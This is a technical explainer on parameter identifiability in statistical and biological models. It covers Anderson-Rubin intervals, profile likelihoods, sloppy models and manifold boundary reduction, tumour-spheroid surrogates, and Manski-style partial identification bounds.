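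Anderson and Rubin had proposed a safer interval in 1949. The analyst picks a candidate slope b and computes q − bp for each period. If b is the true slope, this quantity contains only the intercept and the shift in demand, so it should not vary with fuel cost. The analyst keeps b if a test finds no significant effect of fuel cost, and repeats this for every possible slope. The method never divides by the effect on price, so it works however weak the instrument is, if the exclusion restriction holds.

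The table compares the two 95% intervals when the standard errors are 0.1 and the errors in the two effects are independent.

| Effect on price | Effect on quantity | Usual interval for the slope | Anderson-Rubin interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.55 to −0.45 | −1.81 to −0.55 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −3.77 to 1.77 | every slope |
| 0.1 | −0.3 | −9.20 to 3.20 | below −0.66 or above 2.77 |

In the last row, quantity clearly responds to fuel cost, so the slope cannot be zero, but fuel cost's effect on price could be slightly positive or negative. If the analyst knows that demand slopes downward, the slope must be −0.66 or steeper, with no limit on how steep. This is the same one-sided result as for Km.

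A valid method must sometimes produce an infinite interval. If fuel cost had no effect on price, every demand slope would be consistent with the same distribution of data. A method that covers the true slope 95% of the time, whatever that slope is, would then have to include arbitrarily steep slopes in at least 95% of samples. When the effect is tiny but not zero, the data look almost the same, so the method must still return infinite intervals often. The usual interval is always finite, so it cannot cover the true slope 95% of the time in these cases.

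### Choosing the next experiment

A profile also shows where another measurement would help most. For each value of the fixed parameter that fits the data acceptably, the analyst uses the refitted model to predict the results of possible new experiments, then looks for the experiment where the predictions differ most across those values.

For the enzyme, the acceptable fits predict speeds between 0.89 and 0.92 at a dose of 10, a spread not much larger than the measurement error. At a dose of 100, they predict speeds from 2.8 to more than 9. If the analyst takes one reading there and gets 5.0, with the same error of 0.02, the interval for Km shrinks to between about 91 and 110. Taking nine more readings at the three low doses instead would only lower the interval's upper limit to about 2,000.

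In *Identifiability and observability analysis for experimental design in nonlinear dynamical models*, Raue, Becker and colleagues (2010) used this approach to study Epo, a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. They measured radioactively labelled Epo outside the cells and on their surface. Their model had ten parameters and fitted the 16 data points well, but five of the profiles were flat because the measurements contained no absolute concentrations. When they included the known starting dose of Epo, those five profiles were no longer flat.

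The confidence interval for the rate at which cells return absorbed Epo to the outside still had no lower limit. Along this parameter's profile, predictions for the quantities the researchers had already measured hardly changed, but predictions for Epo inside the cells varied widely. After they measured this too, all ten parameters had finite intervals. They also tested the chi-squared threshold, which is only an approximation in small samples, by simulating 450 datasets from the fitted model. The 95% intervals contained the true values between 92% and 97% of the time, depending on the parameter.

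Liu and colleagues searched for the best intervention in a simulated cell culture that grows towards a maximum density. Growth data alone cannot separate the rates of cell division and cell death from the culture's capacity. Temporarily lowering the capacity, for instance by reducing nutrients, makes all three structurally identifiable. However, lowering it by 50 from 3,900 cells per square millimetre was too weak an intervention to give finite intervals. Lowering it by 200 was enough in the middle of the 25-hour experiment but not at the start, because the young culture was still too sparse for capacity to matter much. Adding a toxin that raises the death rate would not help at any strength, because the model would remain structurally unidentifiable.

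These designs depend on a guess at the parameters. If the enzyme's Km were really 10,000, a dose of 100 would still be low, and the analyst would need to repeat the process after seeing the new reading.

### Cost and local optima

Many parameters may remain undetermined even after careful fitting. In *Using PyBioNetFit to Leverage Qualitative and Quantitative Data in Biological Model Parameterization* (2025), profiles showed that only 14 of the 28 fitted parameters in a cell-signalling model were identifiable.

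Profiles also take a lot of computation, because every point on every curve requires a new fit. In a test with up to 20 parameters, Raue and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters roughly tripled the total running time. *Balancing label resolution and computational cost in dynamical models of lipid metabolism* (Jost, Thiele and Hasenauer, 2026) studied experiments that track fats by feeding cells a series of chemically labelled fatty acids. Modelling five labels instead of one raised the average time per simulation from 2 seconds to 25, and each fit to the paper's simulated data used 5,000 starting points.

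Using a simpler model can save time but weaken the conclusions. Jost and colleagues found that a one-label model and a three-label model both fitted real data from liver cells reasonably well. But the one-label model allowed an unmeasured fat to rise to biologically implausible levels, and most of its parameters had wider intervals.

The many starting points help avoid **local optima**, which are fits that no small change can improve although a better fit exists elsewhere. If a refit gets stuck in one, the profile at that point is too high, and the confidence interval may be too narrow. Jost and colleagues saw several profiles jump abruptly as the refits moved from one local optimum to another. More starting points make such errors less likely, but as *Enforcing Thermodynamic Consistency in Parameter Optimization and Bayesian Inference* (2026) notes, they cannot guarantee finding the best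 fit.

Wang and Hao developed a test that needs less computation because it uses only derivatives at the best fit, but it includes curvature that the Fisher information matrix leaves out. For one HIV patient, intervals from the Fisher matrix were 25 to 31 times wider than those from a much more thorough random sampling method, while the corrected intervals were within 3% of the sampling ones. The test still covers only the area around the best fit, so in the STAT model it gave a finite result for one combination of parameters whose profile flattened out further from the best fit and had no upper limit.

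Some recent biological models use a small neural network in place of an unknown part of the mechanism. *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (2025) extends profiles to these models by refitting the network's weights, together with the other parameters, at every step. It also checks whether the data determine the function the network computes, by fitting the model repeatedly from different random starting weights and comparing the resulting functions. If the functions differ widely but fit equally well, the data do not determine the function. If they agree, the random starts may still all have led to the same solution and missed others.

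## Separating well-determined from poorly determined parameter combinations

A profile likelihood covers one parameter at a time, but data often determine a combination of parameters much better than any single one. The low-dose enzyme readings, for example, determined the ratio Vmax/Km and little else. Such a combination is easy to spot in a model with two parameters, but not in a model with fifty.

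**Sloppiness analysis** looks for these combinations by ranking directions in parameter space according to how much moving along them changes the model's predictions. Daniels, Chen and colleagues (2008), in *Sloppiness, robustness and evolvability in systems biology*, call a direction **stiff** if the predictions change a lot and **sloppy** if they hardly change. A sloppy model has a few stiff directions and many sloppy ones, and the sensitivity of its predictions varies by orders of magnitude across them.

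### Two decaying substances

Suppose a sample contains two radioactive substances. Each gives off a signal of strength 1 at the start, and the signals fade at rates θ₁ and θ₂. A detector records only their sum:

y = exp(−θ₁t) + exp(−θ₂t)

Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007), in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, recommend sums of exponentials as a test problem, because they are easy to compute and show the same pattern as much larger models. Let the readings be at times 0.5, 1 and 2, and let the best-fitting rates be 1 and 1.2. (Swapping the two rates would fit equally well, so we use θ₁ for the slower one.)

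We first calculate how much each prediction changes when a rate changes by a given percentage. Percentages make parameters comparable even if they have different units and very different sizes. Mathematically, we take derivatives with respect to log θ instead of θ, which here gives −θt exp(−θt) for each rate.

| Time | Derivative for log θ₁ | Derivative for log θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.303 | −0.329 |
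| 1 | −0.368 | −0.361 |
| 2 | −0.271 | −0.218 |

The two columns are similar, so a small rise in one rate has almost the same effect as a small rise in the other. A rise in one can therefore largely cancel a fall in the other.

We combine the derivatives into the Fisher information matrix. If each reading has a normally distributed error of size 1, the entry for two parameters is the product of their derivatives, summed over the three times. The first row is (0.3006, 0.2918) and the second is (0.2918, 0.2865). For an error of size σ, we divide every entry by σ². At a perfect fit, this matrix is also the **Hessian** (the matrix of second derivatives) of half the misfit, so it describes how steeply the misfit rises as the rates move away from their best values.

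Finally, we calculate the matrix's eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions in the plane of log θ₁ and log θ₂, and their eigenvalues. Moving a distance d from the best fit along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the misfit by about λd². Pairs of rates that fit equally well therefore form an ellipse around the best fit, and its width along each eigenvector is proportional to 1/√λ.

In the example, the eigenvalues are about 0.585 and 0.0017, so the ellipse is about 19 times as long as it is wide. The eigenvector for the larger one is (0.72, 0.70), which means that raising or lowering both rates together is stiff. The other is (0.70, −0.72), so moving them in opposite directions is sloppy. The predictions confirm this:

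| θ₁ | θ₂ | Signal at 0.5 | Signal at 1 | Signal at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.155 | 0.669 | 0.226 |
| 1.1 | 1.32 | 1.094 | 0.600 | 0.182 |
| 0.9 | 1.32 | 1.154 | 0.674 | 0.237 |

Since adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying rates, moving along the stiff direction changes the product θ₁θ₂, and moving along the sloppy direction mainly changes the ratio θ₁/θ₂. If each reading has an error of 0.001, the standard error is about 0.2% for the product, 3.5% for the ratio and 1.7% for each rate.

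The drug model also had identifiable combinations, but its data contained no information about the others. Here the eigenvalue in the sloppy direction is small but not zero, so better readings would also determine the ratio.

### Loose parameters and tight predictions

The idea of sloppiness became prominent in biology through a model of PC12 cells, which come from a rat tumour. The growth factor EGF makes these cells divide, while another, NGF, makes them develop into nerve-like cells. Both activate the protein Erk, but it stays active much longer after NGF. *The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks* (Brown, Hill and colleagues, 2004) modelled the chain of reactions from the growth factors to Erk with 28 differential equations, and fitted the 48 unknown parameters to 68 data points.

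They made predictions from many parameter sets that fitted acceptably, rather than from the best fit alone. A random search that favoured good fits produced more than 15,000 sets, and they kept 704 that were statistically independent of one another. They ran the model with each of the 704 and treated a prediction as unreliable if it varied widely among them.

The data left every parameter with a 95% interval spanning more than a factor of 50. Yet some predictions were tight, including how Erk activity changes over time after EGF stimulation when a drug blocks one branch of the network. Experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about such interventions.

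In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues checked whether this model was unusual. They collected 17 published models of processes such as cell division, metabolism and daily rhythms. The models had from about ten to more than two hundred parameters. For each model, they calculated how moving the parameters away from their published values would change the time courses of all the modelled substances.

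All 17 models were sloppy. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the ellipse was more than a thousand times as long as it was wide. The eigenvalues were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no obvious gap between important and unimportant combinations. Most eigenvectors mixed many parameters, so the analyst could not just keep the stiff parameters and delete the sloppy ones.

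More data does not necessarily determine every parameter well. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated how precisely parameters could be estimated from 100 data points per parameter, each with an error of 10%, if each model were exactly right. In most of the models, many parameters would still have a 95% interval whose upper end was more than twice its lower end.

Measuring each parameter directly can be a poor way to improve predictions. In the two-substance example, fitting the three readings leaves an error of 1.7% in each rate, but the fitted model predicts the signal at time 1.5 as 0.388 with an error of only 0.0008, because the errors in the two rates largely cancel. If each rate were measured separately with the same 1.7% error, the errors would be independent and the prediction would have an error of 0.008. Each direct measurement would need an error below 0.2% to match the accuracy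 of the fitted model's prediction.

The PC12 model behaves the same way. Predicting Erk activity under the blocking drug involves 24 parameters, and researchers would have to measure all of them to within about 25% to predict it about as well as the fitted model did. If they measured 23 that well but knew the last only to within a thousandfold range, the prediction could become useless. This would happen if the poorly measured parameter were any of about 18 of the 24. The prediction would then be much worse than the original fit's, even though every parameter would be better known.

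Gutenkunst and colleagues therefore advise modellers to fit all the parameters together and judge the model by the uncertainty of its predictions. This is good advice when the prediction depends mainly on stiff combinations, but it is less helpful when the question is about a separate part of the mechanism. In the example, the error in the total signal at time 1 is about 0.0007, but the error in the second substance's share of it is 0.006, about nine times as large.

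These uncertainties can be wrong when calculated from the ellipse, as the curvature-based interval for Km was, because the curvature in sloppy directions is so small that other features of the misfit matter more. In the PC12 model, the ellipse greatly overstated the uncertainty about one protein's activity, compared with random sampling. Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues warn that the ellipse can also understate uncertainty, which might lead researchers to reject a model that fits.

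### The dispute over better experiments

Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010), in *Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design*, were more optimistic about determining the parameters of such models than some researchers, who took the work on sloppiness to mean that fitting could never do it. They searched more than 160,000 simulated experiments on the PC12 model. Each experiment combined different doses of the two growth factors with changes in the amounts of particular proteins. At each step, they added the experiment that most increased the smallest eigenvalue.

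Five experiments were enough to determine all 48 parameters to within 10%. None could do so alone, but each left different combinations undetermined, so together they constrained all of them. *Comment on "Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design"* pointed out that part of the improvement came from having far more effective data points. The five experiments supplied about 7,000, compared with 68 in the original study. But the amount of data cannot explain all of the improvement, because even a large amount from any one of the experiments would have left some combinations poorly determined.

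Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014), in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, argued that sloppiness is the wrong test for whether an analyst can estimate the parameters. They examined six sloppy models, including the PC12 model, and found that all six were at least locally structurally identifiable.

The models could also be practically identifiable while remaining sloppy. One described a chain of 14 reactions with 16 parameters. After well-chosen additional experiments, its confidence intervals averaged 4.7% of the parameter values, and the widest was 10.5%.

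This is possible because sloppiness depends on the shape of the ellipse, while practical identifiability depends on its size. If we halve the measurement error in the two-substance example, both axes of the ellipse and each rate's confidence interval shrink by half, but the ellipse is still 19 times as long as it is wide.

Trying to make the ellipse rounder can even lead to less precise estimates. For a network of six genes, Chis and colleagues compared several ways of choosing experiments within a fixed budget. Confidence intervals averaged 22.8% when experiments were chosen to reduce sloppiness and 16.9% when they were chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue, even though the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest was about 24 times larger in the second case.

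These results show that a sloppy model can have parameters that experiments determine well. But the calculations assume that the model's equations are correct. In *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems*, White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) asked what happens when a model leaves something out, as every biological model does.

The PC12 model describes many reactions with the same Michaelis-Menten law as the enzyme example. This law is an approximation that leaves out the step in which the enzyme binds to the substance it converts. White and colleagues built a 70-parameter version that included this step, and treated that version as the true system. They chose its parameters so that the approximation was accurate to within 10% for every reaction. Then they simulated the five experiments with the 70-parameter version and fitted the 48-parameter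 model to the results.

The 48-parameter model fitted the new experiments badly. With about 7,000 data points, an adequate model would have had a misfit of about 7,000, but the misfit was never below 96,000. The Fisher matrix of the detailed version had about 60 eigenvalues large enough to matter in these experiments, so no model with 48 parameters was likely to fit. The omitted step was unimportant for the original data but mattered in the new experiments.

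After allowing for this misfit, the parameters still appeared much better determined than before, with errors below about 40% instead of factors of 50 to a million. But the model could no longer make useful predictions. Its uncertainty about a protein's activity now covered almost the whole range of possible values.

The detailed version was itself a simulation, so White and colleagues also tested the idea on real data, using a six-parameter model of how gut cells repair their DNA after radiation. The model explained why giving mice a large dose followed by a small one had a different effect from the same doses in the reverse order. On the original 19 experiments, the estimated error from the model's omissions was 0.76 times the measurement noise. When the researchers added experiments chosen to determine the parameters, bringing the total to 35, this error rose to 2.0 times the noise, and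 the model no longer predicted that the order of the doses mattered.

The additional experiments were still useful for understanding the mechanism, because they revealed that the models were incomplete. But a researcher who only needs predictions for conditions like the original ones may do better with the earlier fit, despite its poorly determined parameters. White and colleagues suggest choosing experiments that depend on the same stiff combinations as the prediction of interest, and avoiding conditions where the model's approximations fail. Those conditions are hard to avoid because researchers often do not know in advance which ones they are.

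Analysts should therefore check the fit again after each new experiment, before they interpret the parameters.

### The choice of coordinates

The eigenvalues also depend on how the analyst writes the parameters. Suppose we used ordinary rates instead of their logarithms and wrote θ₂ as 1,200 per thousand seconds instead of 1.2 per second, leaving θ₁ in its original units. The ellipse would become about 11,500 times as long as it is wide, even though the model and the data would be the same.

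Logarithms avoid this problem because changing the units only adds a constant to log θ₂. But they are only one possible choice of coordinates. If we used the stiff and sloppy combinations as coordinates, and measured the sloppy one in units 19 times as large, the ellipse would become a circle. White and colleagues note that a suitable change of coordinates can turn the eigenvalues into any positive numbers.

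Gutenkunst and colleagues defend the usual coordinates by arguing that mutations and experiments act on individual reaction rates. This is a good reason for biologists to care how sensitive a cell is to each rate, but the number of sloppy directions still depends on the choice of coordinates as well as the data.

We can describe a model by its range of predictions, which does not depend on the choice of coordinates. For each pair of rates in the example, the model predicts three readings, which we can plot as a point in three-dimensional space. The points for all possible pairs form a surface called the **model manifold**. Renaming or rescaling the parameters changes the labels on the points but does not move them.

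If the surface is narrower in some direction than the measurement error, even an unlimited change of parameters in that direction makes no noticeable difference. In the low-dose enzyme example, raising an already large Km together with Vmax is such a change. In many sloppy models, the eigenvalues in log parameters are a good guide to the surface's shape because its widths roughly follow their square roots.

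### Removing parameters at a limit

A surface that is very narrow in one direction lies close to its own edge, and the models on the edge have fewer parameters. Transtrum and Qiu (2014), in *Model Reduction by Manifold Boundaries*, used this to develop a way of simplifying models, the **manifold boundary approximation method**. It has four steps:

1. Calculate the Fisher matrix and find the sloppiest direction. In the example, this is moving the two rates in opposite directions.
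2. Follow this direction along the straightest path across the surface of predictions until it reaches an edge. If we bring the rates closer together, the smaller eigenvalue falls from 0.0017 to about 0.0003 at rates of 1.05 and 1.14. It reaches zero when the rates are equal.
3. Identify the limit and put it into the equations. With equal rates, the model becomes y = 2 exp(−θt), which has only one parameter.
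4. Refit the simpler model to the predictions of the original. The best value of θ is about 1.095, and all three predictions are then within about 0.002 of the original ones.

The analyst repeats these steps until the model is simple enough, or until removing another parameter would change the predictions too much. If the readings have an error of 0.01, the one-rate model is as good as the two-rate model. If the error is 0.001, the two models' predictions differ by at most about twice the error, and enough repeated readings would reveal the second rate.

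In a large model, the sloppiest combination usually involves nearly all the parameters, so just fixing it at some value would leave the equations as complicated as before. But the combination changes along the path. In a sum of exponentials with eight parameters, Transtrum and Qiu found that the sloppiest direction involved many parameters at the start but only one decay rate near the edge. That rate was approaching zero, so they could replace its exponential with a constant.

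Exponential models have a third kind of edge, where a rate becomes infinite and its term disappears. Sometimes several parameters approach a limit together, as with the low-dose enzyme. When Vmax and Km both go to infinity with their ratio fixed, its rate law becomes a straight line with slope Vmax/Km.

Transtrum and Qiu applied the method to the PC12 model and reduced it from 48 parameters to 12. The smaller model could fit the same data and make the same predictions. It was also easier to interpret, because they could trace each remaining parameter back to the original ones. For instance, the original model used eight parameters to describe a chain of reactions through which the protein C3G affects Erk. The smaller model replaced these with a single parameter, equal to the product of four of them divided by the product of three others.

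This formula shows how changes inside the cell can offset one another. A mutation that doubles one of the four parameters in the numerator has the same effect on Erk as a drug that halves one of the three in the denominator. If one parameter in the numerator and one in the denominator both double, Erk's response stays the same.

Rewriting the drug model in terms of A, B and C left its predictions for the blood unchanged. Boundary reduction usually changes a model's predictions slightly, so the analyst has to choose which ones to preserve. *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems* (2015) makes this choice part of the procedure. A reduced model may fail in an experiment whose predictions were not chosen, as the Michaelis-Menten law did in White and colleagues' simulation.

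The final model could also depend on the parameter set from which the path begins, and many sets fit the data equally well. Transtrum and Qiu repeated the reduction from several of them and arrived at the same final model.

The method works only when the model's surface is narrow in some directions and has edges that themselves have edges or corners, so that the analyst can keep removing parameters. Transtrum and Qiu give an example of a restricted polynomial model whose surface is a smooth, flattened ball, which is narrow but has no corners. No general test can confirm in advance that a model has the right structure. Transtrum (2016), in *Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models*, found this structure in many types of model, including chemical reactions, compartment models and Markov chains.

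### Simple surrogate models

Another approach is to choose a simple model, called a **surrogate**, that describes the main features of the data, then study how the complicated model's parameters affect those features. The surrogate does not have to be a limit of the complicated model. Browning and Simpson (2022), in *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, demonstrated this with models of tumour spheroids, small balls of cancer cells grown in the laboratory.

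The main example, the Greenspan model, assumes that nutrients enter the ball from outside. As the ball grows, cells near the centre stop dividing and later die. The model has four parameters: the growth rate, the radius at which a dead core appears, the fraction of that radius at which the inner cells stop dividing, and the rate of loss from the dead core relative to the growth rate.

Browning and Simpson simulated three weeks of daily measurements of the ball's outer radius, with an error of 20 micrometres. Profile likelihoods showed that these data determined the growth rate but not the other three parameters. They then used the logistic model as a surrogate. It has only two parameters, a growth rate and a maximum radius, and the data determined both.

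To connect the models, they fitted the logistic model to noise-free radius curves generated from the Greenspan model and recorded how the fitted values changed as they varied each Greenspan parameter. The table shows the effect of a 1% increase.

| Greenspan parameter | Change in logistic growth rate | Change in logistic maximum radius |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | +0.99% | +0.01% |
| Radius at which the core dies | −0.05% | +1.01% |
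| Fraction at which division stops | −0.02% | +0.90% |
| Relative loss from the core | +0.11% | −0.30% |

The last three parameters mainly affect the maximum radius. The data determine this radius well, but a single number cannot determine three parameters. A larger radius for core death, for example, can compensate for a faster loss from the core. The sloppiest direction of the Greenspan model follows the parameter values that leave both logistic parameters unchanged.

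The comparison also helps in planning experiments. During the first few days, the ball grows almost exponentially, and its radius contains very little information about the eventual maximum. Browning and Simpson therefore expected early measurements to determine only the growth rate, and profiles from simulated data for the first five days confirmed this. Measuring the size of the dead core at the end of the experiment adds a third feature, which is enough, together with the growth rate and maximum radius, to determine all the Greenspan parameters.

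A surrogate is easier to set up than a boundary reduction, because the analyst can use a familiar model and does not have to find any limits. But it shows the relationship between the models only numerically, near the parameter values the analyst has tried, and gives no formula like the one for C3G's effect on Erk.

Parameters with the same name can also have different values in the two models. When the Greenspan growth rate was 1, the best-fitting logistic growth rate was 1.21, although the two curves were almost identical. The logistic model assumes that growth slows from the start, so it needs a higher initial rate to match the same curve. A modified Gompertz model, which allows an initial period of exponential growth, gave a rate of 1.00. An analyst who took the logistic estimate as the cells' division rate would therefore overestimate it by about 21%, even with noise-free data.

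## Bounding a quantity that cannot be pinned down

Rewriting or simplifying a model works only if the analyst can do without the undetermined parameters. A government deciding whether to fund a treatment needs to know its effect, even if some other quantity would be easier to estimate. Data that do not determine a quantity may still limit it, as the blood measurements limited k₂₁ to between 1 and 3. **Partial identification** means drawing conclusions, usually bounds, from an identified set that contains more than one value.

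The economist Charles Manski began turning this idea into a general method in the late 1980s. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains it for philosophers of science. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose the quantity that matters for the question, whether or not the data determine it.
2. Work out which values are possible given the data alone.
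3. Add assumptions one at a time, starting with the most credible, and report how much each one narrows the range.

In *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, Tamer (2010) calls the result a "menu of estimates". Readers can go down the menu until they reach an assumption they do not believe.

Manski's **law of decreasing credibility** explains why the order matters: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." An extra assumption can narrow the range, but the conclusion may then be wrong if that assumption is false. The law gives no measure of credibility, which Manski treats as a matter of judgement.

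### A survey with missing answers

Suppose researchers send a yes-or-no question to a random sample of a population. 70% answer, and 60% of those say yes. Let m be the unknown share of the others who would have said yes. The share for the whole population is then

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × m

Since m can be anything from 0 to 1, the population share lies between 0.42 and 0.72. Economists call these limits **worst-case bounds**. The gap between them, 0.3, is the share of people who did not answer, so it would shrink if more people answered. A sample ten times as large would reduce the sampling error in each bound but, at the same response rate, would not narrow the gap.

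Researchers often assume instead that answers are "missing at random", meaning here that m is also 0.6. The estimate is then exactly 0.60, but they cannot test the assumption with their data. A weaker assumption may be easier to defend. If they assume only that non-respondents are no more likely than respondents to say yes, m is at most 0.6 and the share lies between 0.42 and 0.60.

Molinari retells an example Manski used in 1989. Researchers interviewed homeless people and wanted to know how many had a home six months later, but by then they could find only some of them. Having a home might well affect how easy a person is to find, so there was little reason to think the missing answers resembled the ones the researchers collected.

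Worst-case bounds on an average exist only if the possible answers have limits. If 30% of people do not report their income, the average has no upper bound, because the missing incomes could be arbitrarily high. The median is still bounded. If the non-respondents are all poorer than every respondent, they make up the bottom 30% of the population, so the median person earns more than 20/70, or 29%, of respondents. If they are all richer, the figure is 50/70, or 71%. The population median therefore lies between the 29th and 71st percentiles of the reported incomes.

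### The effect of a treatment

Studies of treatments always have missing data, because nobody can observe how a treated person would have done without the treatment. Suppose half the people in a study chose a treatment, and 80% of them had a good outcome, compared with 40% of the untreated. The difference is 0.4, but the people who chose treatment may have been healthier to begin with.

Let a be the success rate that the treated would have had without treatment, and b the rate that the untreated would have had with it. The average effect over everyone is

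½ × (0.8 − a) + ½ × (b − 0.4) = 0.2 + (b − a)/2

Without assumptions, a and b can each be anything from 0 to 1, so the effect lies between −0.3 and 0.7. Manski derived bounds of this kind in 1990. Two assumptions can narrow them:

- **Monotone treatment response** means that treatment never harms: no individual would do worse with it than without it. The treated would then have had a success rate of at most 0.8 without treatment, and the untreated at least 0.4 with it.
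- **Monotone treatment selection** means that those who chose treatment would, on average, do at least as well as the others under either condition. Then a is at least 0.4 and b is at most 0.8.

| Assumption | a | b | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.3 to 0.7 |
| Treatment never harms | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Those who chose treatment would do at least as well | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 0.8 | −0.3 to 0.4 |
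| Both of these | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.4 |
| The two groups would do equally well | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The data halve the range of possible effects, which would otherwise run from −1 to 1. But Molinari points out that worst-case bounds on an average effect always include zero, so one can never tell from the data alone whether a treatment helps or harms. In the table, the lower limit of 0 comes entirely from the assumption that treatment never harms, so it is not evidence that the treatment is safe.

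Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, warn against confusing the two assumptions. Treatment response compares the same person under two conditions, while treatment selection compares two groups under the same condition. A drug could be harmless to everyone even if doctors gave it mainly to the sickest patients. The selection assumption would then be reversed: the treated would do no better than the others under either condition, so a would be at most 0.4 and b at least 0.8. The average effect would lie between 0.4 and 0.7. With the same data, the simple difference of 0.4 is therefore either the largest possible effect or the smallest, depending on who chose treatment.

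The two assumptions in the table can be tested only together. Jointly, they imply that the observed success rate is at least as high among the treated as among the untreated. If the rates had been 0.4 for the treated and 0.8 for the untreated, at least one assumption would have to be false.

Economists have used such assumptions to estimate how much an extra year of schooling raises wages. Monotone response means that more schooling never lowers anyone's wage. Monotone selection means that people who stayed in school longer would earn at least as much on average as the others if both groups had the same schooling. *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling* (Manski and Pepper, 1998) studied white men in a large American survey. It first assumed only that, at any given level of schooling, men with higher scores on an aptitude test would earn at least as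 much on average as men with lower scores, which narrowed the bounds very little. Adding monotone response and monotone selection gave fairly tight bounds.

*Concave-monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection* (Okumura and Usui, 2014) added the assumption that each further year of schooling raises wages by no more than the year before. This substantially lowered the upper limit on the effect of schooling, bringing it into the range of earlier single-number estimates. Those estimates had assumed that every year of schooling has the same effect, but the weaker assumption of diminishing returns was enough to show that much larger effects were implausible.

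Instruments can also narrow bounds. In an example of Manski's, three clinicians treat different patients, and the data on each clinician's patients give different bounds on the survival rate under a treatment: 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If all three groups would have the same survival rate under the treatment, that rate must lie within all three ranges, so between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest range, 0.4 to 0.7, contributes nothing because the other two already exclude everything it excludes. The assumption that the groups would have the same rate is also testable. If the last range had been 0.65 to 1, it would not have overlapped with 0.2 to 0.6, and the assumption would have been false.

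### Sharp and outer bounds

Bounds are **sharp** if they are the tightest that the data and assumptions imply. Wider valid bounds are called **outer** bounds. They contain every possible value, but also some that a more thorough analysis would exclude. If the three clinicians' patients have the same survival rate, the sharp bounds are 0.5 and 0.6. An analyst who looked only at the first clinician's patients would get outer bounds of 0.4 and 0.7.

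An outer bound is enough for a decision if every value inside it leads to the same choice. If the alternative treatment has a known survival rate of 0.3, the outer bound of 0.4 to 0.7 shows that the new treatment is better, and the sharp bound isn't needed. If the alternative has a survival rate of 0.45, the outer bound doesn't show which treatment is better, but the sharp bound does. Outer bounds are also less likely than sharp bounds to reveal a false assumption, because they use less of the information in the data.

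Sharp bounds on separate quantities do not always give a sharp description of all of them together. We can adapt an example from Molinari to waiting times. Suppose two thirds of patients report how long they waited, and their answers are spread evenly between 0 and 3 days. The share of all patients who waited at most one day is between 2/9 and 5/9, and the share who waited at most two days is between 4/9 and 7/9. Both bounds are sharp. But the shares cannot be 5/9 and 6/9, although each is within its bounds, because only 1/9 of all patients would then have waited between one and two days, and 2/9 reported such a wait. The same was true of the drug model, where only some pairs of rates within the two intervals fitted the data.

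Kline and Tamer (2022), in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, argue that economists should not choose assumptions to make sharp bounds easier to derive. A bound is sharp only relative to the analyst's stated assumptions. An outer bound under assumptions the researcher believes may be more useful than a sharp bound under assumptions they do not believe.

Some methods use a model to tighten the bounds without requiring the model to be correct. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) predicts people's outcomes from background characteristics such as age. The bounds are sharp if the prediction model is accurate, and they remain valid if it is wrong, though they may be wider than necessary.

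### Models that permit several outcomes

So far, the missing information has been about people, but it can also be about how a theory's predictions become actual events. Suppose two airlines, A and B, are each deciding whether to fly a route. An airline earns 3 minus its cost if it flies alone, and 1 minus its cost if both fly. Each airline's cost is 0, 2 or 4 and varies from route to route, independently of the other's. Both airlines know both costs, but the economist doesn't know either.

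An airline with a cost of 0 always flies, and one with a cost of 4 never does. An airline with a cost of 2 flies only if its rival stays out. If both have a cost of 2, exactly one will fly, because the second would lose money by joining. The theory does not determine which one flies. Economists call such a model **incomplete**.

Suppose 4% of routes are flown by both airlines, 9% by neither, 50% by A alone and 37% by B alone. The economist wants to know how often each airline has each cost. The table shows three possibilities, all of which correctly predict the 4% and the 9%.

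| Possibility | A's cost is 0, 2, 4 | B's cost is 0, 2, 4 | Routes that A flies alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 20%, 50%, 30% | 20%, 50%, 30% | 31% to 56% |
| A somewhat cheaper | 25%, 55%, 20% | 16%, 39%, 45% | 46% to 67% |
| A much cheaper | 40%, 40%, 20% | 10%, 45%, 45% | 54% to 72% |

The lower limit in the last column counts only the routes where A flying alone is the only possible outcome. The upper limit adds the routes where both airlines have a cost of 2. The data rule out "A much cheaper", because A would then have to fly at least 54% of routes alone. The other two possibilities both fit the data. If costs are equal, A must be winning about three quarters of the contested routes, whereas if A is somewhat cheaper, B must be winning about four fifths of them.

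Economists used to avoid this problem by assuming a rule for contested routes, for instance that the more profitable airline moves first. Another solution was to predict only the number of airlines on a route, which is always one if both have a cost of 2. But this fails when airlines differ enough, because a route might support either one large airline or two small ones.

*Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets* (Ciliberto and Tamer, 2009) made no assumption about who wins contested routes and allowed the answer to differ between markets. It kept every parameter value for which the observed shares fell between the model's lower and upper limits. The data covered 2,742 American markets in 2001, with four individual airlines and two groups of smaller ones.

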